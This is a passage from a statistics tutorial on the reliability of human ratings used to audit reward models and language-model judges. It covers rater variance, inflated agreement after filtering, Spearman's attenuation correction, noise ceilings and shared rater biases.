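If two raters each rate every response, their ratings correlate at 4/(4+2+2), or 0.50. One rater's ratings on two occasions correlate at (4+2)/(4+2+2), or 0.75, because the rater's tastes count as signal. If a different person rated each response, differences in severity between raters would also count as error, and the reliability of a single rating would fall to 4/9, or 0.44.

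Once auditors have estimated the split, they can compare designs before paying for them. Averaging two ratings from the same person halves only the last component, for a reliability of 4/(4+2+1), or 0.57. Averaging one rating from each of two people halves the last two components and gives 0.67 for the same number of ratings. To separate the components, the auditors need some responses that several people have rated and some that the same people have rated more than once. For an accurate estimate, ten Hove and colleagues advise at least three raters per response, so the two in the running example are a bare minimum.

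*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) gives a larger example, using simulated data in which language models rate 120 short written requests. Repeated ratings by the same model with the same instructions agreed at 0.91 to 0.94, but the reliability of a single rating was only 0.74 for predicting the ratings of other models given differently worded instructions. Four further repeats raised it only to 0.78, while spreading four ratings over two models and two wordings raised it to 0.88. Kishore chose the variances, so the numbers are not findings about real raters, but they show how misleading repeats can be when raters have strong individual tastes.

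Some judgments can only be checked by asking the same person again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants compared answers to their own past questions, some of which drew on personal details about them, so nobody else could serve as a second rater. The study therefore had participants repeat 75 comparisons, and their choices matched the first time 68.0% of the time. Agreement was higher, at 34 of 46, when they had first called one response much better. The researchers then tested their reward model only on those clearer preferences, which makes the test less noisy but leaves out the close calls.

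In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar pairs of responses were, and later rated some pairs again in the opposite order. They gave exactly the same rating for similarity in meaning in 19 of 24 cases and for similarity in form in 18 of 24. Different annotators agreed less about meaning than about form. With 24 cases this is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that people can disagree with one another while each remains consistent.

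### Adjusting for harsh and lenient raters

Variance components describe the pool of raters as a whole. Item-response models, which come from educational testing, estimate how severe each person is, so that auditors can adjust that person's ratings. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used one called the many-facet Rasch model. It describes the odds that a rater gives a response a rating of $k$ rather than $k-1$:

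$$\ln\frac{P(k)}{P(k-1)}=\theta-\delta-\rho-\tau_k$$

Here $\theta$ is the quality of the response, $\delta$ is the difficulty of scoring well on the criterion, such as coherence, $\rho$ is the rater's severity, and $\tau_k$ is the rater's own threshold for moving up to $k$. This $\rho$ is unrelated to reliability. The thresholds show whether a rater avoids the ends of the scale.

The data were 6,312 ratings that 15 trained raters had given to summaries from 19 sources, including several language models and human writers. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe, and one of the severe raters also kept to the middle of the scale. T5, which had not been trained on human feedback, had the highest raw average of the models. After the adjustment, two models trained on human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish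 present this as a proof of concept. The new ranking calls for caution because they could not fit all the sources together. They fitted the statistical model to each source separately, and comparing the results assumes that the separate scales match.

When every rater in an audit rates every response, differences in rater severity do not affect the correlation, so estimating it does not require adjusting for them. The adjustment is more useful when a large pool of raters divides up the responses. Some responses must then be rated by more than one person, because otherwise a harsh rater cannot be distinguished from one who happened to get bad responses.

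### Reliability figures for preference datasets

Dataset creators report widely varying levels of inter-rater agreement, and much of the variation comes from which ratings they kept. All values below are quadratically weighted kappas.

| Dataset | What the raters judged | Ratings included | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Helpfulness, 0 to 4 | Initial collection | 0.465 |
| HelpSteer2 | Helpfulness, 0 to 4 | After quality control and filtering | 0.706 |
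| HelpSteer2 | Helpfulness, 0 to 4 | After also dropping disputed responses | 0.791 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Strength of preference | After filtering and dropping disputed pairs | 0.890 |
| MultiPref, reanalysis | Strength of preference | Four raters per pair | 0.268 |
| HelpSteer2, reanalysis | Difference in helpfulness | Disputed pairs restored | 0.389 |

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) explains the first three figures. At least three people rated each response, and two more joined if the first three were far apart. Kappa for helpfulness was initially 0.465. It rose to 0.706 after the researchers and their contractor clarified the instructions, reviewed the annotations, removed annotators whom they distrusted or who often disagreed with others, and kept only the three ratings that agreed most. Dropping responses on which the remaining ratings still differed by more than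 two points raised it to 0.791. In all, they excluded about half of the annotations from the dataset.

The same treatment raised kappa for coherence from 0.169 to only 0.428. Coherence averaged 3.64 out of 4 in the final dataset, so raters had few real differences to agree on.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, asked three to five people which of two responses was better and by how much. They too kept the three most similar answers and dropped pairs on which those three still differed widely. The 0.890 measures agreement among the answers they kept, over 40,476 pairs.

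Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied disagreement between annotators in *Diverging Preferences*, so they restored the disagreements that filtering had removed. Their 0.389 for HelpSteer2 is not directly comparable with the 0.706, because they computed it on the difference between two responses' scores rather than on the scores themselves. A closer comparison is HelpSteer2-Preference, a companion dataset of direct preferences, which has a kappa of 0.878 after filtering. Asking for a preference directly may give more consistent answers than subtracting two ratings, but filtering probably accounts for much of the gap between 0.389 and 0.878.

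### Why filtering by agreement inflates reliability

In an extreme case, five raters each label every pair of responses by tossing a coin. At least three of the five labels for a pair always match, so keeping the three that agree most produces perfect agreement and a kappa of 1. The labels still contain no information, and a sixth person would agree with them half the time.

Dropping disputed responses has a similar effect. Suppose the developer in the running example discards the 32% of responses on which the two raters differ most. If the ratings are normally distributed, the correlation between the raters rises from 0.50 to 0.82. But on the remaining responses, a new rater's ratings would correlate at only 0.55 with either original rater's, and two new raters' ratings would still correlate at 0.50. This is because the developer has kept the responses on which the original raters' errors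 happened to be similar, and other raters' errors are no smaller on those responses.

Some of the improvement in HelpSteer2 may have other causes. Clearer instructions can make people more consistent, and removing careless annotators improves the pool, as long as those who remain do the later ratings. The average of three similar ratings may also be a good label for training. The published figures do not show how much each step contributed. As an estimate of agreement for a new rater from the same pool, 0.706 is probably too high, and 0.890 almost certainly is.

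An auditor who applies a reliability figure from filtered ratings to unfiltered ones will underestimate the noise. It is better to estimate reliability from the audit's own ratings, before discarding any. If those ratings have already been filtered, new raters can rate a random sample of the responses.

### Whether every rating expresses a preference

Low reliability can mean that error obscures people's opinions, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (ICML 2026) that people giving feedback for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) sometimes have no opinion to obscure. They draw on a 1964 study in which people answered the same political questions at different times, often with little connection between their answers. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes, which people give to be cooperative or to avoid looking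 ignorant. In other cases people form a preference on the spot, from whatever the question brings to mind, and a different wording leads to a different preference. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that developers should check whether annotations express preferences before considering how to combine them. They exempt many ordinary comparisons, where one response is clearly better, and are most concerned about value-laden judgments such as harmfulness.

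Part of their evidence comes from PRISM, a dataset in which some people rated an identical exchange more than once. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers examined 44 cases in which a person's ratings of the same exchange differed by at least 15 points, and classed 25 of them as non-attitudes, which is 57% of the inconsistent cases, not of all ratings. The classification also depended on the researchers' own view of whether the content gave anyone a reason for a preference, so the evidence is partly circular.

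In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, from 0 to 100. On three pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording, a person's two ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 in 17%.

Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, so the inconsistency did not cancel out like symmetrical noise. Part of this difference may arise because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so filtering by consistency favors people who see harm in almost everything. Ghafouri and colleagues do not claim that the filtered verdicts are more correct, and they leave open whether a reward model would do better with them.

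One objection is that variable answers can still carry information. Someone who prefers response A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and training a reward model on that preference is reasonable. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this where the variation reflects real, conflicting considerations, but reject it where the person has no preference or the answers depend on irrelevant features such as the order of the responses.

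Repeating a question once cannot separate a weak preference from a non-attitude. Ignoring ties, we would expect the 68.0% agreement in the memory study if everyone had an 80% chance of choosing their favorite each time. We would also expect it if people had firm preferences in 36% of the comparisons and chose at random in the other 64%. Asking a third time would not help, because all three answers would match in 52% of cases either way. If the question were asked a fourth time, all four answers would match in 41% of cases under the first explanation and 44% under the second, but it would take thousands of comparisons to tell them apart.

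The ratings are equally reliable under both accounts, because a coin toss and a wavering opinion are both random error for the purpose of correcting a correlation. Answers that depend on the wording or the order are more serious. If every rater sees the same wording in the same order, they may all lean the same way. Their agreement then goes up, and the reliability estimate counts the shared lean as signal. Auditors can prevent the order effect by randomizing which response comes first.

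## Correcting a validity estimate for random rater noise

About half the variance in a single rating is error, so even a flawless reward model could not correlate perfectly with one person's ratings. In 1904, Charles Spearman showed how much random error lowers a correlation, an effect called attenuation, and how to estimate what the correlation would be without the error.

### Spearman's formula

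Take the equation for ratings, $X = T + E$, and let $S$ be the reward model's score. If the raters' errors have nothing to do with the scores, $E$ adds nothing to the covariance, and $S$ has the same covariance with the ratings as with the true scores. But the ratings are more spread out than the true scores. Their standard deviation is larger by a factor of $1/\sqrt{\rho}$, where $\rho$ is the reliability. A correlation is a covariance divided by both standard deviations, so

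$$r_{SX}=\frac{\mathrm{cov}(S,T)}{\sigma_S\,\sigma_X}=r_{ST}\sqrt{\rho},\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad r_{ST}=\frac{r_{SX}}{\sqrt{\rho}}$$

In the running example, the corrected validity is 0.45 divided by the square root of 0.50, or 0.64. A later section gives the margin of error.

The developer could also average the two raters first. The scores correlate at 0.52 with the average, whose reliability is 0.67, and 0.52 divided by the square root of 0.67 is again 0.64. The match is not evidence that the assumptions hold, because both calculations use the same covariances. Dividing 0.52 by the square root of a single rater's reliability, 0.50, would give 0.73, which is too high.

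The formula also assumes that the raters' errors are independent of each other and of the reward model's scores. The next section covers cases where they are not.

### Which errors to correct for

Spearman's full formula divides the observed correlation by the square roots of both measures' reliabilities. With a fixed reward model, only the ratings need this correction, because the model gives the same response the same score every time, so its scores contain no random error. Any systematic errors, such as overrating long answers, will recur whenever the developer uses the model, so the validity estimate should still reflect them. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), which compares how psychological scales correlate in people and in language models, corrects only the human side for a similar reason.

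Personnel psychologists follow the same rule, although their tests do contain random error. An employer hires on the scores that applicants actually get, errors included. Oh and Le (2024), in *Operational validity/correlation coefficients are still valid for evaluating selection procedure effectiveness*, therefore divide the observed validity by the square root of the reliability of the job ratings alone. (They also correct for range restriction, which has its own section below.)

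A language model judge can give a different score each time it reads the same response. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026), a judge scored eight attempts at each of 39 tables, and scored every attempt three times. All three scores were identical for 68.6% of the attempts, but the same attempts scored highest all three times for only 16 of the 39 tables. Part of this noise comes from the sampling temperature, a setting the developer controls that determines how random a language model's output is. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of judges that mark essays, attributes between 38% and 100% of the variance between repeated runs to temperature, depending on the judge.

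Whether to correct for a judge's noise depends on how the developer will use the judge. If it will score each response once, the noise will affect every selection, so the audit should leave it in. If the developer plans to average four runs, the audit should use averages of four. If two runs correlate at 0.80 and a single run has a corrected validity of 0.64, the average of four runs would have a validity of 0.69, and no number of runs could raise it above 0.71. *LLM Judges as Raters* notes that repeated runs make an estimate more precise but do not remove the bias caused by a judge's consistent mistakes.

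### Noise ceilings

The square root of the reliability, called the noise ceiling, is the highest correlation with the ratings that any reward model can be expected to reach. *SCRIBE* (2026), for instance, uses the noise ceiling to judge how well models predict people's ratings of words' meanings. In the running example, the ceiling is 0.71 for one rater, 0.82 for the average of two and 0.89 for the average of four. The corrected validity is the observed validity divided by the ceiling.

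Parkinson, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing*, collected 3,669 ratings of how safe 494 street images looked, about seven per image. A model's predictions correlated at 0.262 with the average ratings. Random rater noise limited the achievable correlation to 0.737, so the corrected correlation is only about 0.36 (0.262 / 0.737), and most of the shortfall came from the model. With a single rating per image, the limit would have been roughly 0.37.

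*Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) points out that the agreement between two people, which developers sometimes treat as the limit for a machine, is lower than the noise ceiling. Two raters in the running example correlate at 0.50 because both make random errors. A perfect reward model would make none, so it would correlate at 0.71 with either of them. A reward model with a corrected validity of 0.80 would correlate at 0.57 with a rater, which is higher than the 0.50 between raters but not suspicious.

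A more useful human yardstick is a single rater's correlation with the true scores, which is also the square root of the reliability. In the running example, the reward model's correlation of 0.64 is slightly worse than a single rater's 0.71. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) makes a similar comparison for the fluency of language learners. The average of 80 trained raters was reliable enough that a perfect scorer could correlate with it at 0.99. The formulas predicted a correlation of 0.60 for one trained rater, and the measured value was 0.62. A machine can therefore fall well short of the 0.99 ceiling and still do better than a single rater.

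### The version for preference pairs

Many audits collect preferences instead of ratings. Assume that each pair has one better response and that every rater picks it with the same probability $q$, independently of the others. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

$$p=q^2+(1-q)^2,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad q=\frac{1+\sqrt{2p-1}}{2}$$

as long as raters do better than chance. The reward model, with a true accuracy of $a$, likewise matches a rater when both are right or both are wrong. Its observed accuracy $A$ is $aq+(1-a)(1-q)$, and rearranging gives

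$$2A-1=(2a-1)(2q-1)$$

Doubling an accuracy and subtracting 1 puts it on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On that scale, the correction is Spearman's formula again, with $2p-1$ as the reliability, where $p$ is the share of pairs on which raters agree. If raters agree on 73% of pairs, each is right 83.9% of the time, so even a perfect reward model would match a rater on only 83.9% of pairs. A model that matches raters on 70% of pairs has a true accuracy of about 79.5%.

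*TripScore* (2025), on rating travel plans, applies a version of this correction with three possible labels. People agreed with each other 71.7% of the time and with a model 60.3% of the time, which implies that the model was right in 68.9% of cases. The same assumptions predict that three annotators will all agree in about 59% of cases, which matches the observed rate. This match is only weak support for the assumptions, because a pairwise agreement of 71.7% forces the three-way figure to lie between 57.5% and 71.7% however the errors arise. With two labels, the comparison would not test the assumptions, because pairwise agreement would determine three-way agreement exactly.

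The correction can be far off when raters differ in accuracy. Suppose one rater is right 95% of the time and the other 70%. The formula would estimate from their agreement that each is right 80% of the time. A reward model with a true accuracy of 75% would then get a corrected accuracy of 87.5% if the audit used only the better rater's labels, and 67% if it used only the worse rater's. Averaging the observed accuracy over both raters brings the corrected figure to 77%.

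Unequal pairs are harder to deal with. Figures of 73% and 70% fit at least three different situations:

| Assumption about the pairs | True accuracy of the reward model |
|---|---|
| All pairs are equally difficult | 79.5% |
| Pairs are random, and scores and ratings are jointly normal | 75.7% |
| 46% of pairs are obvious to everyone, and raters toss a coin on the rest | 93.5% on the obvious pairs, undefined on the rest |

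The second row uses the accuracy formula from the section on criterion validity to convert both percentages to correlations. Agreement between raters on 73% of pairs corresponds to a correlation of 0.66 between their ratings, and 70% accuracy corresponds to a correlation of 0.59. Dividing 0.59 by the square root of 0.66 gives 0.72, which converts back to 75.7%. Assuming equal difficulty gives a higher answer because raters and reward models both tend to be right about lopsided pairs and wrong about close ones, so they match more often than that assumption allows for. The second row is probably the most realistic for randomly drawn pairs. An auditor with graded ratings can avoid the problem by correcting the correlation instead of the accuracy.

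*TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' preferences between AI-generated designs, proposes a different human ceiling for preference pairs. This ceiling is the average share of five raters who sided with the majority, which was 0.741. Each rater's own vote counts toward that majority, so five raters choosing at random would average 0.69.

### Accept-or-reject labels

Developers also use judges, or reward models with a cutoff, to accept or reject responses. Two error rates then matter. The sensitivity $s$ is the chance of accepting an acceptable response, and the false-positive rate $\alpha$ is the chance of accepting an unacceptable one. If a share $\theta$ of responses is acceptable, the judge accepts a share $w=s\theta+\alpha(1-\theta)$. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, solve this for the share that is really acceptable:

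$$\theta=\frac{w-\alpha}{s-\alpha}$$

A judge that accepts nearly everything has a small gap between $s$ and $\alpha$, and dividing by that gap magnifies every error in the estimates.

Auditors have to estimate $s$ and $\alpha$ from human labels, which also contain errors. Consider 1,000 responses, 600 of them acceptable. People accept 90% of the acceptable responses and 20% of the others, so they accept 620. The judge accepts 90% of the acceptable responses and 30% of the others. If its errors are independent of the people's, it will accept 510 of the 620 responses that people accepted and 150 of the 380 that they rejected. An auditor who trusted the labels would estimate the judge's sensitivity at 82% and its false-positive rate at 39%.

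If the auditor knows the human error rates, perhaps from responses with checkable answers, the same formula gives the acceptable share as (0.62 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20), or 60%. The 620 accepted responses must then include 540 acceptable ones and 80 others, and the 380 rejected responses must include 60 acceptable ones and 320 others. Solving $540s+80\alpha=510$ and $60s+320\alpha=150$ gives the judge's real rates, $s$ = 90% and $\alpha$ = 30%.

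The difference becomes serious when the responses change. Suppose optimization raises the share of acceptable responses to 90%, so that the judge accepts 84%. Correcting the 84% with the judge's real error rates gives 90%, but using the error rates measured against the labels gives an impossible 104%.

### What random noise leaves unbiased

Random rater noise lowers correlations and accuracies, but it does not bias the average rating of responses with a given reward model score, or the slope of ratings on those scores. The errors average out, so both have the same expected value as they would if true scores replaced the ratings.

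Suppose the ratings in the running example have a standard deviation of 2 points. At a reliability of 0.50, the true scores have a standard deviation of 1.41. For each standard deviation of reward model score, ratings rise by 0.45 × 2, or 0.90 points, and true scores rise by 0.64 × 1.41, which is also 0.90. Keeping the better-scoring of two responses therefore gains about 0.51 points by either calculation, so the developer can predict the gain without the correction. Using the corrected validity with the uncorrected standard deviation would wrongly inflate the predicted gain to 0.72 points.

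Noise does make the slope less precise. With error-free ratings, about 75 responses would estimate it as precisely as 200 do here.

The opposite slope, of reward model scores on ratings, is biased by rater noise. If the developer averages the scores of responses grouped by rating, the highest-rated group will include some responses whose raters happened to be generous. A reliability of 0.50 halves this slope, so the reward model will seem to undervalue the best responses more than it does. Noise also distorts the share of responses above a cutoff. At the same reliability, if the ratings are normal with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, 16% of them exceed 7, compared with 8% of the true scores.

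### An audit with very low reliability

*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compares language model judges with American workers who rated AI responses to tasks from their own occupations. The ratings ran from 1 to 9, and 7 meant good enough to use without edits. Lyu and Thompson tested 33 judges, each a different combination of model, prompt and settings, against 4,501 ratings.

The judges ranked responses better than chance. Their median accuracy on pairs was 0.631 and the best reached 0.658, although a simple word-frequency model trained on other workers' ratings reached 0.643. The judges were much less accurate about the level of the scores. Workers rated 61.1% of the responses acceptable, while the judges' figures ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%. In all 33 configurations, the average score differed from the workers' by more than sampling error could explain, and the median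 difference was 1.18 points below the workers' average. Random noise in the workers' ratings lowers the measured accuracies, but it averages out, so it can't explain the differences in average score.

Lyu and Thompson also correlated average scores with average ratings across occupations, where rater noise was a much larger problem. To estimate the reliability of an occupation's average rating, they split its raters into random halves and correlated the two halves' averages across 237 occupations. The median correlation was 0.049. Under the Spearman–Brown formula, this implies a reliability of 0.093 for the full averages and a ceiling of about 0.30 on the correlation between scores and ratings.

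One of the judges, a model fine-tuned on workers' ratings, correlated at 0.254 with the occupation averages. Dividing by the ceiling gives 0.83, but this estimate is too imprecise to tell whether the judge is mediocre or nearly perfect. The reported interval for the split-half correlation runs from 0.010 to 0.087, and the corrected correlation would be 1.8 at the low end and 0.63 at the high end.

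Lyu and Thompson don't offer 0.30 as a general ceiling. Their reliability estimate mixes disagreement between raters with differences between the tasks that happened to represent each occupation. They could not estimate reliability for individual responses, because each had only one rating. The best judge's rank correlation with those ratings was 0.263. Correcting for rater noise would raise it to about 0.37 if a single rating had a reliability of 0.50, and to about 0.83 if the reliability were 0.10. Having a second person rate even a few hundred responses would have narrowed this range considerably.

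### Corrected values above 1

The corrected correlation exceeds 1, which is impossible for a true correlation, whenever the estimated reliability is smaller than the square of the observed correlation. This usually happens because the reliability estimate is too low, either by chance or because the reliability index doesn't suit the ratings. In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, reliabilities estimated from very short questionnaires were too low and inflated the corrected correlations.

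Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, show how badly this correction can fail. They took two measures of how difficult an image is for a model to learn and correlated them within each of 100 classes of about 500 images. Both measures change when the model is retrained, so they averaged two training runs and corrected for the remaining noise. The corrected correlation exceeded 1 in magnitude in 70 of the 100 classes, and the largest was about 24,000.

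They also prove that the mean squared error of Spearman's correction is infinite in any finite sample under fairly general conditions. The estimated reliability $\hat\rho$ has some chance, however small, of being just above zero. The squared correction is proportional to $1/\hat\rho$, and the average of $1/\hat\rho$ over values arbitrarily close to zero is infinite. The argument holds even if only one measure is unreliable, so it applies to audits of reward models too. In practice, the problem matters only for small samples with low reliability. In the running example, the estimated reliability would have to fall from 0.50 to 0.20 before the corrected validity reached 1, which is very unlikely with 200 responses.

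Li and Ni propose correcting only when a significance test shows that the reliability is above zero, and then dividing by an upper confidence bound on the reliability, which makes the correction smaller. They tested this rule in simulations where both measures had a reliability of 0.2 and the true correlation was 0.4. With 50 units, the rule usually made no correction, and its mean squared error was 0.12, the same as with no correction at all. Spearman's formula, with impossible values capped at 1, had an error of 0.52. With 500 units, the rule cut the error from about 0.11 to 0.05. In the running example, the rule would give a corrected validity of 0.61 instead of 0.64.

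Researchers disagree about what a value above 1 means. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), which compares the internal workings of language models, takes it as a sign that the assumptions are false. Moss (2019), in *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error*, warns that sampling error may explain it equally well, and that researchers may wrongly conclude that the two measures capture the same thing. If the whole confidence interval lies above 1, the assumptions are probably wrong, and if it reaches well below 1, the audit was too small to tell. Reporting a value of 1.3 as 1 hides the problem and makes the reward model look perfect.

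### Whether to correct at all

One objection to the correction is that it estimates agreement with a rater who makes no random errors, and no such rater exists. The developer measured a correlation of 0.45 but reports 0.64, a value not observed in the data.

The true score is an average over a population of raters, so a developer can get closer to it by hiring more of them. The correction predicts how much the correlation would rise with more raters. If ten people rated each response in the running example, the reward model's scores should correlate at about 0.61 with the average of their ratings. A developer who doubts this prediction can test it by collecting the extra ratings for part of the audit sample.

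Another objection is that the correction rewards bad measurement, because it raises the validity estimate more when reliability is lower. LeBreton, Scherer and James (2015), in *Corrections for Criterion Reliability in Validity Generalization*, argue that this has happened in personnel psychology. Earlier studies found that tests explain at most about 16% of the variance in job performance, while newer ones put the figure as high as 36% for a single test. LeBreton and colleagues attribute much of the increase to researchers accepting very low reliabilities when making corrections. When they applied the usual corrections to several tests at once, the combined share of variance explained looked implausible.

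Oh and Le defend the correction and reply that a low reliability is not necessarily wrong. They were answering other critics, who had proposed squaring the observed validity and multiplying by 4, which is the same as assuming a reliability of 0.25, correcting and then squaring. Oh and Le point out that a test with an observed validity of 0.60 would then explain 144% of the variance. But Spearman's formula also gives an impossible result at that reliability, a correlation of 1.2, so the dispute is really over which reliability to assume. An observed validity of 0.30 becomes 0.60 if the reliability is 0.25, and 0.42 if it is 0.50, the low end of the range that Oh and Le cite from reviews of the evidence. An auditor should therefore report the observed validity and the reliability next to the corrected figure.

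Even an accurate reliability estimate doesn't show whether the audit used the right raters. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) found that one judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with experts' ratings of news summaries but only 0.03 to 0.07 with crowdworkers' ratings of the same summaries. Both groups' average ratings were reliable, so correcting for noise would not have revealed the conflict.

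In *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) prefer not to estimate agreement with an unseen truth. If labels are right 90% of the time, a classifier that matches 90% of them could be perfect, or it could be right only 80% of the time and share all of the labels' mistakes. They recommend scoring against one rater at a time and averaging the results, at least where disagreement reflects legitimate differences of opinion or where mistakes about clear cases matter more. A developer who wants to know how well scores predict the opinion of one randomly chosen person can use 0.45 without correction.

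To make such a figure easier to interpret, Resnick and colleagues propose rater equivalence, the number of human raters whose combined judgment does as well as the machine. Auditors set some raters aside as the standard, combine the others into panels of different sizes, and find the panel size whose predictions of the standard are about as good as the machine's. The same idea works with correlations. In the running example, one rater correlates at 0.50 with another. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of two raters would correlate at 0.58 with another rater, and the average of three at 0.61. The reward model correlates at 0.45, so it is worth less than one rater, while a reward model at 0.60 would be worth between two and three.

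Comparing 0.45 with 0.50 does not require dividing by an estimated reliability, so it cannot produce an impossible value. It does require enough raters for each response, and two are enough only to compare the reward model with one person. Combining the panel's ratings badly makes the reward model look better than it is. Rater equivalence also depends on the pool of raters, because the same reward model will be equivalent to more raters if they are careless.

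## When rater errors are shared or depend on the response

Spearman's correction works only if the raters' errors are independent of one another and of the reward model's scores. But raters usually come from one pool, follow the same instructions and read the same text, so they may make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes raise the agreement between raters, and the correction counts them as part of the true score.

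### A liking that all the raters share

In the running example, the two raters' ratings correlate at 0.50. If a rating has a variance of 1, the raters have 0.50 of that variance in common, but the correlation doesn't show where it comes from. Suppose that 0.35 of it reflects intended quality and 0.15 reflects a liking for long answers, and that length has nothing to do with quality. With quality $Q$ and length $L$ both in standard deviations, a rating is

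$$X=\sqrt{0.35}\,Q+\sqrt{0.15}\,L+E$$

where $E$ is the individual rater's own error, with a variance of 0.50. If $E$ is unrelated to the reward model's scores $S$, then

$$r_{SX}=0.59\,r_{SQ}+0.39\,r_{SL}$$

The audit gives the left-hand side, 0.45, which leaves one equation with two unknowns. If the reward model's scores correlate at 0.5 with length, their correlation with quality is about 0.43. If they are uncorrelated with length, their correlation with quality is about 0.76. The audit data and the corrected validity of 0.64 are the same in both cases. In both, 0.64 is the correct estimate of the correlation with true scores, which include the average rater's preference for long answers, but it is the wrong estimate of the correlation with quality.

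The difference matters when the developer uses the scores to select responses. Keeping the higher-scoring of two responses raises quality by 0.43 standard deviations if the reward model's scores don't depend on length, but by only 0.24 if they rise with length, as the raters' do. In the second case, it also raises length by 0.28 standard deviations, more than it raises quality.

Hiring more raters from the same pool would not reveal the problem, because the scores would correlate at 0.61 with the average of ten raters whether or not the reward model favors long answers. Correcting with a lower reliability figure would not help either. A developer who knew that quality accounted for only 0.35 of the variance, and divided 0.45 by the square root of 0.35, would get 0.76 in both cases, which is correct only for the reward model whose scores don't depend on length.

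The standard correction can also be too pessimistic. If a developer has trained a reward model not to favor longer responses, and its scores correlate at −0.2 with length, their correlation with quality is 0.89. An audit with these raters would make that reward model look no better than the others.

Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) simulated this advantage for models that share people's mistakes in *AltRA-Test*. Their test checks whether agreement within a panel of raters falls by more than a small margin when a language model's label replaces one person's. In the simulation, each item had one tempting wrong label, which raters chose in half of their errors. Models that were more accurate than the people passed the test in every run when their errors also favored the tempting label, but in only 91% of runs when they did not. The effect is modest, but it penalizes models that avoid people's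 mistakes. Omar and colleagues describe shared errors as a limitation of every test that uses human labels as its reference.

Agreement can still be a good guide where people are mostly right. The same researchers ran their test on 300 images with known labels, which people identified correctly 94% of the time. For 44 of 45 combinations of model and prompt, the test's result matched a direct comparison of the model's accuracy with that of people. However, raters have many more tastes they might share when judging the quality of a long answer than when recognizing objects in pictures.

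### Mistakes that cluster on hard pairs

Audits that use preference pairs can give wrong results even if no two raters share a bias. The correction for pairs assumes that every pair is equally difficult. Suppose instead that half the pairs are easy and half are hard, and that on each pair the raters and the reward model make mistakes independently.

| | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
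| A rater picks the better response | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| The reward model picks the better response | 95% | 60% | 77.5% |
| Two raters agree | 100% | 52% | 76% |
| The reward model matches a rater | 95% | 52% | 73.5% |

An auditor sees only the 76% and the 73.5%. Doubling each and subtracting 1 gives 0.52 and 0.47. Dividing 0.47 by the square root of 0.52 gives 0.65, which converts back to an accuracy of 82.6%, compared with a true accuracy of 77.5%.

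To see where the extra five points come from, let $u$ be a rater's accuracy on a given pair, doubled and reduced by 1, and let $v$ be the same quantity for the reward model. The true value is the average of $v$, but the correction computes

$$\frac{\overline{uv}}{\sqrt{\overline{u^2}}}$$

where the bars denote averages over pairs. The two are equal if all pairs are equally hard for the raters. Otherwise the result depends on whether the reward model does well on the same pairs as the raters. A reward model that is right 77.5% of the time on easy and hard pairs alike would get a corrected accuracy of 72.9%. So two reward models with the same true accuracy would come out almost ten points apart, and the audit would favor the one that struggles where people struggle.

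The problem is worse if the hard pairs mislead people instead of just confusing them. Suppose raters and the reward model are each right on only 40% of the hard pairs, perhaps because the wrong answer sounds more confident. Two raters still agree on 52% of those pairs, and the reward model still matches a rater on 52%, because the agreement rate is the same whether each is right 60% or 40% of the time. Every number the auditor sees stays the same, including the corrected accuracy of 82.6%, but the true accuracy is now 67.5%.

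Separating the pairs by difficulty would solve the first version of the problem. The correction gives the true values, 95% and 60%, when applied to each half separately. *Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan et al., 2025) recommends a similar split, by how uncertain the human labels are. It reports that machine labels can appear to match people as well as people match each other when many items have uncertain labels, but fall well short when the human labels are consistent. In the table, too, the reward model matches a rater exactly as often as another rater does on the hard pairs, but less often on the easy ones.

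Auditors should not use the same two raters both to sort the pairs and to score the reward model. In the example, the raters would agree on all the easy pairs and, by luck, on 52% of the hard ones. An auditor who kept only those pairs and trusted the labels would measure an accuracy of 80.9%, which is again too high for the full set. A separate group of raters can do the sorting, or the auditor can sort by something known in advance, such as whether a question requires specialist knowledge. Splitting does not correct the error from misleading pairs, because the correction on the hard half would still give 60% when the true accuracy was 40%.

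*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* tries to allow for such errors during training by modifying the Bradley–Terry model so that a preference carries less information when the annotator probably lacked the knowledge to judge. In its tests, the resulting reward models gave more weight to factual accuracy than those trained in the usual way. The method needs an estimate of what each annotator knows, and agreement between annotators cannot provide one.

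### Biases in reward models and in ratings

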